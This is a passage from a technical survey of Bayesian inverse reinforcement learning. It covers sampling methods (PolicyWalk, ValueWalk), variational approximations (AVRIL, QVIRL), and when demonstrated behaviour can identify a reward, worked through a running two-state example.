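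### The 2007 mixing theorem

MCMC is useful only if the walk gets close to the posterior in a reasonable time. Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk does so within an error of ε after

O(N² log(1/ε))

steps, if the prior is uniform and the limit on the rewards, R_max, shrinks at least as fast as 1/N.

The proof relies on a 1993 result by Applegate and Kannan about random walks on a cube. Let f be the logarithm of the density. The result uses two numbers. L measures how steep f is: if no reward changes by more than x, f changes by at most L·x. κ measures how far f is from being concave: along the line between any two rewards, f may dip below the straight line joining its values at the ends by at most κ. The number of steps is then

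O(N² · R_max² · L² · e^(2κ) · log(1/ε))

Ramachandran and Amir use the unnormalised likelihood, so f(R) is β times the sum of the Q*-values of the observed actions. Every Q*-value lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ). With n observations, f therefore lies between −c and c, where

c = β·n·R_max/(1 − γ)

To bound κ, they fix an arbitrary policy π and replace each Q* with Q^π. The resulting function f_π is linear in the rewards, is never above f, and is never more than 2c below it. For a point R′ = λR1 + (1 − λ)R2 on the line between two rewards,

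f(R′) ≥ f_π(R′) = λf_π(R1) + (1 − λ)f_π(R2) ≥ λf(R1) + (1 − λ)f(R2) − 2c

so κ is at most 2c. For the steepness, they divide the largest possible difference in f by a distance of order 1/N, which isn't valid for two rewards that are closer together than that. Their conclusion is still right, because changing every reward by at most x changes each Q*-value by at most x/(1 − γ). L is therefore at most βn/(1 − γ), and the whole bound becomes

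O(N² · c² · e^(4c) · log(1/ε))

The proof uses N for the number of observations as well as the number of states. If n = N and R_max is proportional to 1/N, c does not grow with N, and only N² log(1/ε) remains.

### How little the theorem covers

The condition that keeps c constant also makes the demonstrations nearly useless for inferring the reward. (This objection and the next come from working through the proof, and neither seems to have been published.) Since f stays between −c and c, the best reward is at most e^(2c) times as likely as the worst, or e^(4c) if the likelihood is normalised, however many states and observations there are. As the number of states grows, the same limited information has to determine more unknown rewards.

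For example, fifty separate copies of the two-state example form an MDP with 100 states. Suppose β is 2 and the learner sees one move from each state to the second state of its copy. With rewards between −1 and 1, the posterior probability that the second state is the better one is about 77% in each copy. With R_max = 1/100, which is the case the theorem covers, the demonstrator acts almost at random and the probability is 50.3%.

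The argument with f_π is also unnecessary. Any function that stays between −c and c has a κ of at most 2c, because it can't dip by more than its range. The proof therefore uses almost nothing about MDPs and would apply to any density that is smooth enough and nearly flat.

Ramachandran and Amir write that a small R_max is "not really a restriction", because rescaling the rewards after computing the mean doesn't change the optimal policy. But sampling smaller rewards with the same β gives the posterior for a less reliable demonstrator, and rescaling its mean doesn't recover the original posterior mean. To keep the original posterior, the learner has to raise β by the same factor by which it shrinks the rewards. Their product then stays the same, so c is proportional to the number of observations, and with n = N the bound grows exponentially in N. In the fifty-copy example with R_max = 1, c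 is 400 and the factor e^(4c) has 695 digits.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for informative demonstrations, but its enormous upper bound doesn't prove that the walk is slow. Here, the posterior splits into fifty independent two-dimensional problems, each of which is easy.

A better theorem would need another approach, because the standard guarantees for sampling don't apply to f. They apply to log-concave densities, which have a single peak and logarithms that curve downwards. V*(R) is the maximum of V^π(R) over all policies, and each V^π(R) is linear in the rewards. A maximum of linear functions is convex, and Choi and Kim state this as a theorem for both V* and Q*. With a uniform prior, the unnormalised log-density is therefore convex, whereas the guarantees require it to be concave. It also never falls when a reward rises, since discounted visit counts can't be negative, so its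 maximum is always at the point where every state has the reward R_max, as in the two-state example.

The normalised log-likelihood is a difference of convex functions, and may be neither convex nor concave. It is concave in the two-state example because the difference in value between the two actions is linear in the rewards. In general, it can have several peaks, as Ramachandran and Amir expect, but under their theorem's conditions the valleys between the peaks must be shallow.

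When Topper and colleagues inferred reward machines with a high β, they encountered deep valleys that can trap the search at local optima. They used simulated annealing, which flattens the likelihood by raising it to the power 1/T and lowers the temperature T during the search. On their recharging task, T fell from 500,000 to 200. Even at T = 200, the 25,000 recorded actions carried only as much weight as 125 would have without flattening.

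Direct evidence that PolicyWalk samples correctly is limited. Ramachandran and Amir plotted sampled rewards for two states of a 16-state MDP next to rewards that had produced the same trajectory, and the two sets of points looked alike.

Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem doesn't apply to infinite state spaces, and that a bound proportional to N² soon becomes "vacuous" for finite approximations of them. For example, dividing each of six continuous variables into 20 intervals gives 64 million states and an N² of about 4 × 10¹⁵.

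### Is exact inference provably hard?

Chan and van der Schaar call exact Bayesian inference over rewards intractable without proving it, and there seems to be no published hardness theorem for the problem. We lack a fast algorithm with a guarantee, but that isn't evidence that none can exist.

The posterior is tractable at both extremes of β. At β = 0, it equals the prior. As β → ∞, with a uniform prior and the demonstrator's action known in every state, it becomes uniform over the feasible reward set. This set is convex, so known algorithms can sample from it in polynomial time. The question remains open for intermediate values of β and for demonstrators whose behaviour the learner has seen in only some states.

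### Following the gradient to the MAP estimate

When only the MAP estimate is needed, gradient ascent can replace sampling. Choi and Kim prove that V* and Q* are differentiable with respect to the rewards almost everywhere. Where the optimal policy is unique, it stays optimal under any small change to the rewards, so the gradient of each value is the vector of expected discounted visit counts under that policy. V* and Q* can fail to be differentiable only at rewards where the optimal policy changes.

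Their algorithm starts with a reward, solves the MDP, and takes a step in the direction that increases the posterior. It stores each policy it finds with the linear inequalities that describe the rewards for which that policy is optimal. If the next reward satisfies a stored set of inequalities, the algorithm reuses the policy and its matrix inverse; otherwise, it solves the MDP again. In the two-state example with a uniform prior, a climb that starts at (0, 0) goes straight to (−1, 1). Always going to state 2 is optimal for every reward on this path, so the algorithm needs to solve the MDP only once.

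On a 24×24 grid, the gradient method converged much sooner than MCMC, which needed many more iterations and had to solve an MDP in each one. The gap widened when Choi and Kim increased the number of reward weights from 36 to 144. The time axis of their plots runs to 80 seconds for 36 weights and 800 seconds for 144. Storing policies made the gradient method between 1.5 and 4.2 times as fast. For the problems with 576 and 1,024 weights, they report results for the gradient method but not for MCMC.

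The method has two costs: it may stop at a local peak, and it gives no measure of uncertainty.

### Sampling fewer rewards

How and Michini (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, keep MCMC but concentrate on states similar to those the demonstrator visited. They argue that a few demonstrations can't reveal the reward across a large state space, so sampling it for every state wastes effort. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the method measures similarity with a kernel function and includes only states similar enough to a visited one. How and Michini report substantially faster convergence with solutions of the same quality.

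A state may be informative because the demonstrator avoids it. If the shortest route to a goal crosses a square that the demonstrator always walks around, the detour is strong evidence that the square has a low reward. A sampler that leaves out unvisited states can miss this evidence unless its kernel treats the square as similar to its neighbours.

### Variational inference

Chan and van der Schaar were interested in medicine, where a learner has records of doctors' decisions but no model of how patients respond, and can't ethically experiment. Solving an MDP in such settings may mean training a neural network for hours, and MCMC would have to repeat this thousands of times.

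They use variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The learner chooses a simple family of distributions and looks for the member q closest to the posterior. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The learner can minimise it without knowing P(D) by maximising

E_q[log P(D | R)] − KL(q, prior)

The first term favours rewards that explain the data, and the second keeps q near the prior. In the AVRIL method, a neural network takes a state and returns the mean and variance of a normal distribution over that state's reward.

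The likelihood still needs Q-values for every reward that q might produce. AVRIL avoids computing them by training a second network that gives a single set of Q-values for the whole distribution. Any set of Q-values implies a reward of Q(s, a) − γ·Q(s′, a′) for each recorded transition. AVRIL adds λ times the log-density of this reward under q to the objective, and trains both networks together with no inner planning loop. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that training is faster than MCMC by a factor of roughly the number of samples MCMC would need.

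They admit that the shortcut is "theoretically suspect", since one set of Q-values can belong to only one reward. The shortcut also damages the uncertainty estimates. All three terms in the objective as printed are sums over the recorded transitions, so repeating every record ten times multiplies the objective by ten and leaves its solution unchanged. But the exact posterior for the two-state example moved a long way towards (−1, 1) when the number of observations rose tenfold.

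The width of q depends heavily on λ instead. With a standard normal prior and an implied reward of 0, the best variance is 1 − λ. A small λ keeps q close to the prior, and at λ = 1 q collapses to a point. Bajgar and colleagues observed both effects in experiments. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also tested AVRIL and found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing which demonstration to request next.

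### Sampling values instead of rewards

Going from rewards to values requires planning, but going from values to rewards takes only a subtraction. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds an MCMC method, ValueWalk, on this asymmetry. It proposes a set of optimal Q-values and recovers the reward from the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

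ValueWalk computes the prior probability from the reward and the likelihood from the Q-values, without solving an MDP. If rewards depend only on the state, it samples state values instead of Q-values. In the two-state example, suppose it proposes V* = (1, 2). The best next state is always state 2, so each state's reward is its value minus 0.5·2, which gives rewards of (0, 1). The Q-value of moving to state 2 is 0.5·(2 − 1) = 0.5 higher than that of moving to state 1, so with β = 2 the likelihood of each observed move is 0.73, as before.

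The prior is a density over rewards. To convert it into a density over Q-values, the method multiplies it by the determinant of I − γP, where P contains the transition probabilities under the policy that the Q-values imply. The determinant corrects for how the conversion stretches or compresses regions of the space. In practice, leaving it out did not significantly change the samples. The paper proves that if the walk over Q-values is a valid sampler, the rewards it produces follow the correct posterior.

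The calculation is simple enough that its gradient is also easy to compute, so ValueWalk uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient to propose rewards that are far from the current one but still probable. To separate the effect of the simpler calculation from that of the sampler, the paper also includes results for PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table shows seconds of computing per effective sample, where the effective sample count adjusts for the similarity of successive samples.

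| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Better proposals account for a factor of about 13, and sampling values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. At these rates, a thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk almost three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes.

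The faster method was no less accurate on the nine-state grid, where statistical tests found no significant difference between the two methods' samples for any of the nine rewards. The comparison doesn't cover the larger grids.

The nine-state posterior also shows what a normal approximation loses. The demonstrator walked around a bad square to reach a goal that ended the episode. The goal's reward could be positive, or slightly negative if the other squares were worse, because reaching the goal would then prevent larger losses. The rewards of different squares were therefore strongly correlated, and some of their distributions were far from normal. AVRIL's distributions were much narrower, and the true rewards of the goal and the bad square were extremely unlikely under them. AVRIL also rated the bad square no lower than most others, because the demonstrator never visited it and AVRIL had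 no model of the environment. A version with a model did rate the bad square lower.

For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that outputs Q-values. On three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, it matched the demonstrator with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL. But it took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

PolicyWalk remains useful alongside ValueWalk. The 2025 active-learning paper used ValueWalk where every state had its own reward and PolicyWalk in a more structured environment, probably because ValueWalk needs as many unknown rewards as values. If a few weights determine all the rewards, most sets of values don't correspond to any rewards those weights can produce.

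### Larger problems and language models

Bajgar and colleagues' Q-based variational method, QVIRL, combines the two ideas. It fits a joint normal distribution to the Q-values, including their correlations, and derives the distribution of rewards from it. The Bellman equation contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum of normal variables isn't normal, so QVIRL replaces it with a normal distribution of approximately the same mean and variance. It also approximates the average probability of each observed action.

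Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 random 8×8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference posterior. In the last row of the table, returns are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an optimal policy gets 100.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
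| Distance of predicted actions from ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals were about as reliable as the reference's, while AVRIL's were badly overconfident, even though Bajgar and colleagues had tuned its λ on separate grids. QVIRL's predicted actions, however, were only slightly closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's were (third row). QVIRL was also weaker on unlikely outcomes. A cautious policy chosen using QVIRL had an average return of 49.7 over the worst 10% of the reference posterior, compared with 62.1 for one chosen using ValueWalk.

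QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, which Bajgar and colleagues describe as a first for Bayesian IRL. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong method that returns no posterior. QVIRL predicted held-out actions much better than IQ-Learn. No reference posterior exists for problems this large, so the reliability of QVIRL's reward intervals has been checked only on small grids.

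*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, another recent paper, sorts demonstrators into groups with different rewards, and its method still requires planning for every sample. The amount of computation grows with both the number of trajectories and the number of groups, and the paper calls parallel computing essential for practical use.

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts AVRIL to infer a reward from the text that a language model should imitate. It notes that AVRIL's joint training is difficult because the reward keeps changing while the Q-values are learned, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning holds the reward fixed. A language-model version that keeps AVRIL's single set of Q-values is likely to be overconfident about the reward too, and the reference posterior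 needed to check this would be far harder to compute than on a grid.

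## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about the reward

The demonstrations limit what any algorithm can learn about the reward, however fast it is. To find that limit, theorists assume unlimited perfect data, so that the learner knows the environment and the demonstrator's policy, meaning the probability of every action in every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a long enough record provides both if the demonstrator keeps returning to every state and trying every action, because the observed frequencies then converge to the true probabilities. If all the rewards that produce exactly this policy differ only by some transformation, such as adding a constant, the reward is identifiable up to that transformation.

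### What an optimal policy reveals

An optimal policy reveals only that the true reward lies in the feasible set. In the two-state example, the learner learns only that r2 ≥ r1, however long it observes the policy.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide this ambiguity into two parts. "Representational" ambiguity covers constant rewards and the reward's scale and offset, and it remains whatever the environment. They compare choosing a scale to choosing between dollars and cents. "Experimental" ambiguity comes from the particular environment, and watching the agent elsewhere can reduce it. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Another square, y, may also be rewarding, but too weakly to draw the agent away from x. Watching the agent in a maze with different walls could show that it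 goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven. If the discount factor were 0.8 and the other squares had no reward, the reward at y would have to be at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of the reward at x.

The feasible set is larger when rewards may depend on actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe all the rewards that share a given set of optimal actions. To build one, choose any number ψ(s) for each state, and compute

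ψ(s) − γ · Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · ψ(s′)

for every action. Give each optimal action exactly this reward and every other action any smaller one. The numbers ψ(s) are then the optimal values. In the two-state example, there are four state-action rewards, and one can freely choose two values and the two amounts by which the inferior actions fall short. Perfect knowledge of the optimal policy therefore puts inequalities on the four rewards but no equation.

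Ties between optimal actions make the reward slightly more ambiguous, because the learner can't tell which other policies would do as well unless the demonstrator shows every optimal action.

### What a noisy policy reveals

A demonstrator that sometimes chooses the worse action reveals more, because the frequency of its mistakes depends on how much reward they lose. The two usual models are the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which applies the exponential formula to Q*, and the entropy-regularised demonstrator, which maximises its total reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. At each step, this bonus is 1/β times the entropy of its choice, −Σ_a π(a|s)·log π(a|s).

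Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised demonstrators can rank the same options differently. Suppose that β is 1 and a demonstrator must choose between a dead end worth 1 and a junction with two roads, each worth 0.9. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator compares 1 with 0.9 and is more likely to choose the dead end. An entropy-regularised demonstrator values the junction at 0.9 + log 2, or about 1.59, so it usually goes there. Skalse and Abate suggest that the entropy-regularised model may suit people who take a direct train instead of a slightly faster journey with connections they could miss.

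For the entropy-regularised demonstrator, the values satisfy

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ_a exp(β · Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

and the policy is

π(a|s) = exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Taking the logarithm of the policy and solving for the reward gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

The learner knows everything on the right except V, and Cao and colleagues prove that the policy contains no information about V. Any function v of the state can replace V in the formula, which then defines a reward R. For this reward, exp(β · (R(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · v(s′))) equals π(a|s) · exp(β · v(s)). The action probabilities sum to 1, so summing over actions gives exp(β · v(s)), and v satisfies the equation for the values. That equation has only one solution, so v is the value function of the new reward, and the optimal policy for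 that reward is the observed one.

Every function of the state therefore yields a reward that fits the policy perfectly, and no other rewards fit. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n degrees of freedom remain, one per state.

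In the two-state example, suppose β is 2 and the demonstrator goes to state 2 with probability 0.73 from either state. The table shows three rewards that produce this policy. Each of the last four columns gives the reward for one transition.

| v(1) | v(2) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.66 | −0.16 | −0.66 | −0.16 |
| 1.31 | 2.31 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.31 | 1.31 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

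In the first row, the demonstrator is rewarded for moving to state 2 but not for being there. The second row is the state reward (0, 1), which rewards being in state 2. In the third, being in state 1 is better than being in state 2, but the reward for leaving state 1 is so high that the demonstrator usually leaves.

The Boltzmann-rational model has the same number of degrees of freedom. Its policy reveals how far each action's Q* lies below the best one in the same state, and the optimal values are again free. The reward is

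R(s, a) = (1/β) · log(π(a|s)/π_max(s)) + v(s) − γ · Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · v(s′)

where π_max(s) is the probability of the most likely action in s. With v = 0, this is the mean reward that Lazzati and Metelli derived for their own prior, which explains why it did little more than reward imitation.

### Potential shaping

The terms containing v are an instance of potential shaping. A designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and changes the reward for each transition to

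R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves optimal policies unchanged. The proof adds up the extra terms along a trajectory s0, s1, s2 and so on:

(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + γ²(γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)) + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. After t steps, only γ^t · Φ(s_t) − Φ(s0) remains, and the first term tends to zero because there are finitely many states and γ is below 1. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every trajectory from s0 by −Φ(s0), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

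Every Q*(s, a) also falls by Φ(s), regardless of the action, so the differences between actions in each state don't change. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator therefore behaves as before. An entropy-regularised one does too, because its entropy bonus depends only on its policy. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state.

Since the proof does not use the transition probabilities, shaping is undetectable in every environment with the same γ. A second change, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, is undetectable only in the environment where the learner observed the behaviour. If an action can lead to several states, one can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another so that the expected reward stays the same. S′-redistribution also includes giving any reward to transitions that never happen. Skalse and Abate prove that two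 rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy exactly when the rewards differ by shaping and redistribution.

### Assumptions about the reward that reduce the ambiguity

Much of this freedom disappears if the reward depends only on the state. Two state rewards produce the same entropy-regularised policy only if the difference between their value functions has the same expected next value under every action. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only ones with this property. In the two-state example, one action leads to state 1 and the other to state 2, so the function must be equal in both. The learner can then calculate the gap directly:

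r2 − r1 = (2/β) · log(π(2)/π(1))

where π(1) and π(2) are the probabilities of going to each state. With β = 2 and π(2) = 0.73, the gap is 1. If the learner doesn't know β, it learns only the product of β and the gap, which in this case is 2. Only the gap's sign is then certain, although the limits on the rewards mean that the gap can't exceed 2, so β must be at least 1.

For deterministic moves, the condition simplifies, and the state reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. This criterion makes precise a condition that Fu, Luo and Levine gave in 2018. A corridor can violate it. If the corridor from state 1 leads to state 2 and the agent can never leave state 2, the agent has no choices after it enters the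 corridor. Raising r2 by 0.5 and lowering the corridor's reward by 0.5 then leaves the value of entering unchanged, so no behaviour can distinguish the two rewards.

The assumption of a state-only reward is partly testable. In the two-state example, it implies that the demonstrator goes to state 2 with the same probability from both states. If the demonstrator goes there 90% of the time from state 2 but 60% from state 1, no state-only reward fits. In such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest using least squares to find the value function that makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action.

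A deadline can help identify the reward even if the reward depends on the action. Kim and colleagues showed this in 2021 for deterministic environments with a reward that stays the same over time, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random ones. On its last move, the demonstrator has no future to consider, so the odds of its choices reveal the differences between immediate rewards. On the move before, the odds also depend on how much better one state is than another with one move left. Two moves are therefore enough to identify all four rewards in the two-state example up to a constant. More generally, if moves are deterministic, the agent can stay in its starting state, and every state is at most d moves away, a deadline after d + 1 moves is sufficient. However, the learner has to see many runs and know the reward for where each run ends.

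Economists fit similar models, called dynamic discrete choice models, as in John Rust's 1987 study of when a manager replaces bus engines. A standard way to remove the ambiguity is to set the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. This fixes v, but it can recover the wrong reward. In the two-state example, if going to state 1 is the reference action, the result is a reward of 0.5 for moving to state 2 from either state, even if the demonstrator's true reward is for being in state 2.

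### Two demonstrators with the same reward

A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor or environment gives the learner a second expression for R(s, a). Setting the two expressions equal yields

v1(s) − γ1 · Σ_s′ T1(s, a, s′) · v1(s′) − v2(s) + γ2 · Σ_s′ T2(s, a, s′) · v2(s′) = (1/β) · log(π2(a|s)/π1(a|s))

where the subscripts refer to the demonstrators. The right-hand side is an observed number, and the left-hand side is linear in the 2n unknown values. There are nk such equations. A constant reward changes the values but not the policies, so at least one degree of freedom always remains. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the equations leave no other freedom.

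Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run before anyone collects data. The coefficients of the unknown values form a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. In the two-state example with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the matrix has four rows, four columns and rank 3, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

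Changing the discount factor works because it affects only how much the demonstrator values future rewards. The table shows the probability of going to state 2 when β is 2, for a demonstrator that is rewarded for moving to state 2 and for one that is rewarded for being there.

| Discount factor | Likes moving to state 2 | Likes being in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
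| 0.9 | 73% | 86% |

The two are indistinguishable at 0.5 but not at 0.9. When only the discount factor changes, the rank condition is the same as Cao and colleagues' condition for identifying a state-only reward from one demonstrator. In linear-quadratic control, the setting of Kalman's original problem, they find that two discount factors are always enough.

The rank condition often holds in practice. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. On a 10×10 grid, they recovered the reward up to a constant from two demonstrators who faced different amounts of random movement, and also from two with different discount factors.

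But the rank only determines whether an exact solution is possible. If the two discount factors are 0.5 and 0.51, the test still succeeds, but the second demonstrator in the table would go to state 2 with probability 73.5% instead of 73.1%. Small errors in the estimated policies would hide this difference. Errors in the transition probabilities also matter, because a tiny change to a matrix can raise its rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for estimated probabilities, which requires the matrix to be far enough from losing rank.

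Some rewards cannot be identified from any number of demonstrators. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes independently of everything else. The agent receives any extra reward for rainy days whatever it does, so its choices cannot reveal that reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that the same holds for any "exogenous" variable, such as wind or a stock market, even if the variable behaves differently for different demonstrators.

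A model of company investment illustrates both this problem and a way around it. The state is the company's capital and its productivity, which fluctuates independently of the company's decisions. With 20 levels of each, there are 400 states, and identification would require a rank of 799. Two companies facing different fluctuations gave a rank of only 552. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: output, remaining capital and investment. This was enough to identify the three weights exactly. The reward had no undetermined additive constant, because no combination of these features is constant.

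### Environments chosen by the experimenter

An experimenter who can design environments freely can learn a lot about the reward, even from a perfectly optimal agent. Amin and Singh give a two-stage procedure for doing so, assuming that the reward depends only on the state and that the experimenter sees the agent's full policy.

1. Pair off the states, and in each pair let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. All pairs fit into one environment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
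2. In every other state s, let the agent choose between staying for ever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The agent prefers to stay if R(s) is higher than the gamble's average reward. Adjust α by repeated halving, in all the states at once, until the agent is nearly indifferent.

This identifies the reward up to scale and offset, with an error of at most ε when rewards are scaled so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. For d states, it takes on the order of log(d/ε) experiments. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, it takes fewer than 30 experiments.

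If the two states are the whole world, even this experimenter could learn no more than the original demonstrations show, because every pair with r2 above r1 becomes (0, 1) after removing scale and offset. The corridor's known reward of 0 changes this, because (0, 1, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0) are not rescaled copies of each other. An agent in state 1, offered a gamble between the corridor and state 2, would accept any chance of reaching state 2 under the first reward but would require at least a 90% chance under the second.

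Amin and Singh acknowledge that few experimenters have such power, so they also consider an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed list of environments. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that would remove the most volume from the feasible set if the agent gave its least helpful response. If some strategy achieves a certain reduction in volume with n experiments, the greedy algorithm comes within ε of that reduction in at most n · ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the initial volume.

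One experiment tested how well the reward could be recovered from a single environment, using 10×10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. It applied a version of Ng and Russell's linear program to 100 random mazes with ten values of the penalty. Even the best combination of maze and penalty had an average error of more than 5 in its worst-estimated square.

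### Whether the ambiguity matters for the intended use

A learner seldom needs the exact reward, so Skalse and Abate compare the ambiguity left by the data with the ambiguity that the intended use allows. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same answer to the user's question.

Data from an optimal demonstrator that shows all its best actions are enough to find an optimal policy for the original environment. They are not enough to rank all policies, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. In the three-state version of the example, the rewards (0.5, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.5) both make going to state 2 optimal, but they rank the other two states in opposite orders. This matters if something later prevents the agent from reaching state 2. Data from a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised demonstrator determine the full ranking,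 because shaping and redistribution never change it.

Skalse and Abate prove that these guarantees fail if the transition probabilities change at all, because none of the three kinds of demonstrator provides enough information to guarantee an optimal policy in the new environment. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing shaping, redistribution and scale. The distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when the rankings are opposite. For any observed policy, some pairs of rewards that fit the data are at a distance equal or arbitrarily close to 1 in the new environment.

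The two-state example shows how even a small change can produce this result. Moves always succeed there, so the demonstrations don't constrain the reward for trying to reach state 2 and ending up in state 1, which could be −1,000. If moves in the new environment fail 1% of the time, this lowers the expected reward of trying to reach state 2 by about 10, which outweighs everything the learner observed.

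Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. Shaping the state reward (0, 1) with γ = 0.5 and a potential of 0 in state 1 and 3 in state 2 gives a reward of 0 for staying in state 1, 1.5 for moving from there to state 2, −2 for moving back and −0.5 for staying in state 2. With a discount factor of 0.5, going to state 2 is still optimal everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, the repeated penalty of −0.5 for staying in state 2 outweighs the single penalty of −2 for leaving, and going to state 1 is optimal everywhere. Under the original reward, going to state 2 is optimal for both discount factors.

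Both theorems are about the worst case over all possible rewards, and a learner with more information can do better. If β is known and all rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward for failed moves can shift an action's expected reward by at most 0.02 when moves fail 1% of the time. A reward that depends only on the state cannot be redistributed at all. With more than one demonstrator, the learner can also check in advance whether what it has learned is enough for a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two demonstrators leads to an optimal policy in a third environment exactly when watching a demonstrator there would add no further information, which is another condition on the ranks of matrices.

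A learned reward can lead to an optimal policy in a new environment even when the true reward is unidentifiable. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid with exogenous wind. After watching four demonstrators under different wind distributions, the learner had not found the true reward, but the reward it learned led to the optimal policy under a new wind distribution. In the company model, the learned reward also led to the optimal policy at a third level of fluctuation. The unidentified part of the reward in such cases is a term that the agent can't influence in the new environment either.

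### How margins and posteriors settle what the data leave open

When behaviour does not determine the reward, a maximum margin method chooses one by convention. Ng and Russell's program returns (−1, 1) for every reward pair with r2 above r1 if the penalty is small. A longer record or a more careful estimate of the policy does not change that, but data from more environments can. Amin and Singh extend the program by imposing the optimality conditions of all the environments together and taking the smallest gap in each state over environments as well as actions. Each new environment can shrink the feasible set, so that the choice of reward depends less on the margin.

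In Bayesian IRL, the prior decides. Write the rewards in the two-state example in terms of their gap g = r2 − r1 and their midpoint m = (r1 + r2)/2. The likelihood depends only on g, so it cancels when we condition on the gap:

P(m | g, D) = P(D | g) · P(m | g)/P(D | g) = P(m | g)

For a given gap, the posterior for the midpoint is the same as the prior, whatever the data. The earlier posterior mean of (−0.26, 0.26) has a midpoint of zero because the prior was symmetric around zero, so the negative value for state 1 doesn't show that the demonstrator dislikes that state.

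This can determine what the agent does elsewhere. Suppose that unlimited data and a known β have fixed the gap at 0.1. In the corridor version of the example, leaving state 1 is then better only if r1 is at most 0.1. With a uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1, r1 is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 0.9, so the probability that leaving is better is 58%. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1 instead, the probability is 11%. Further demonstrations in the original environment would not change either probability, but observing an optimal demonstrator once in the corridor would show whether leaving is better. The margin method recommends leaving under both sets of reward limits and gives no measure of uncertainty.

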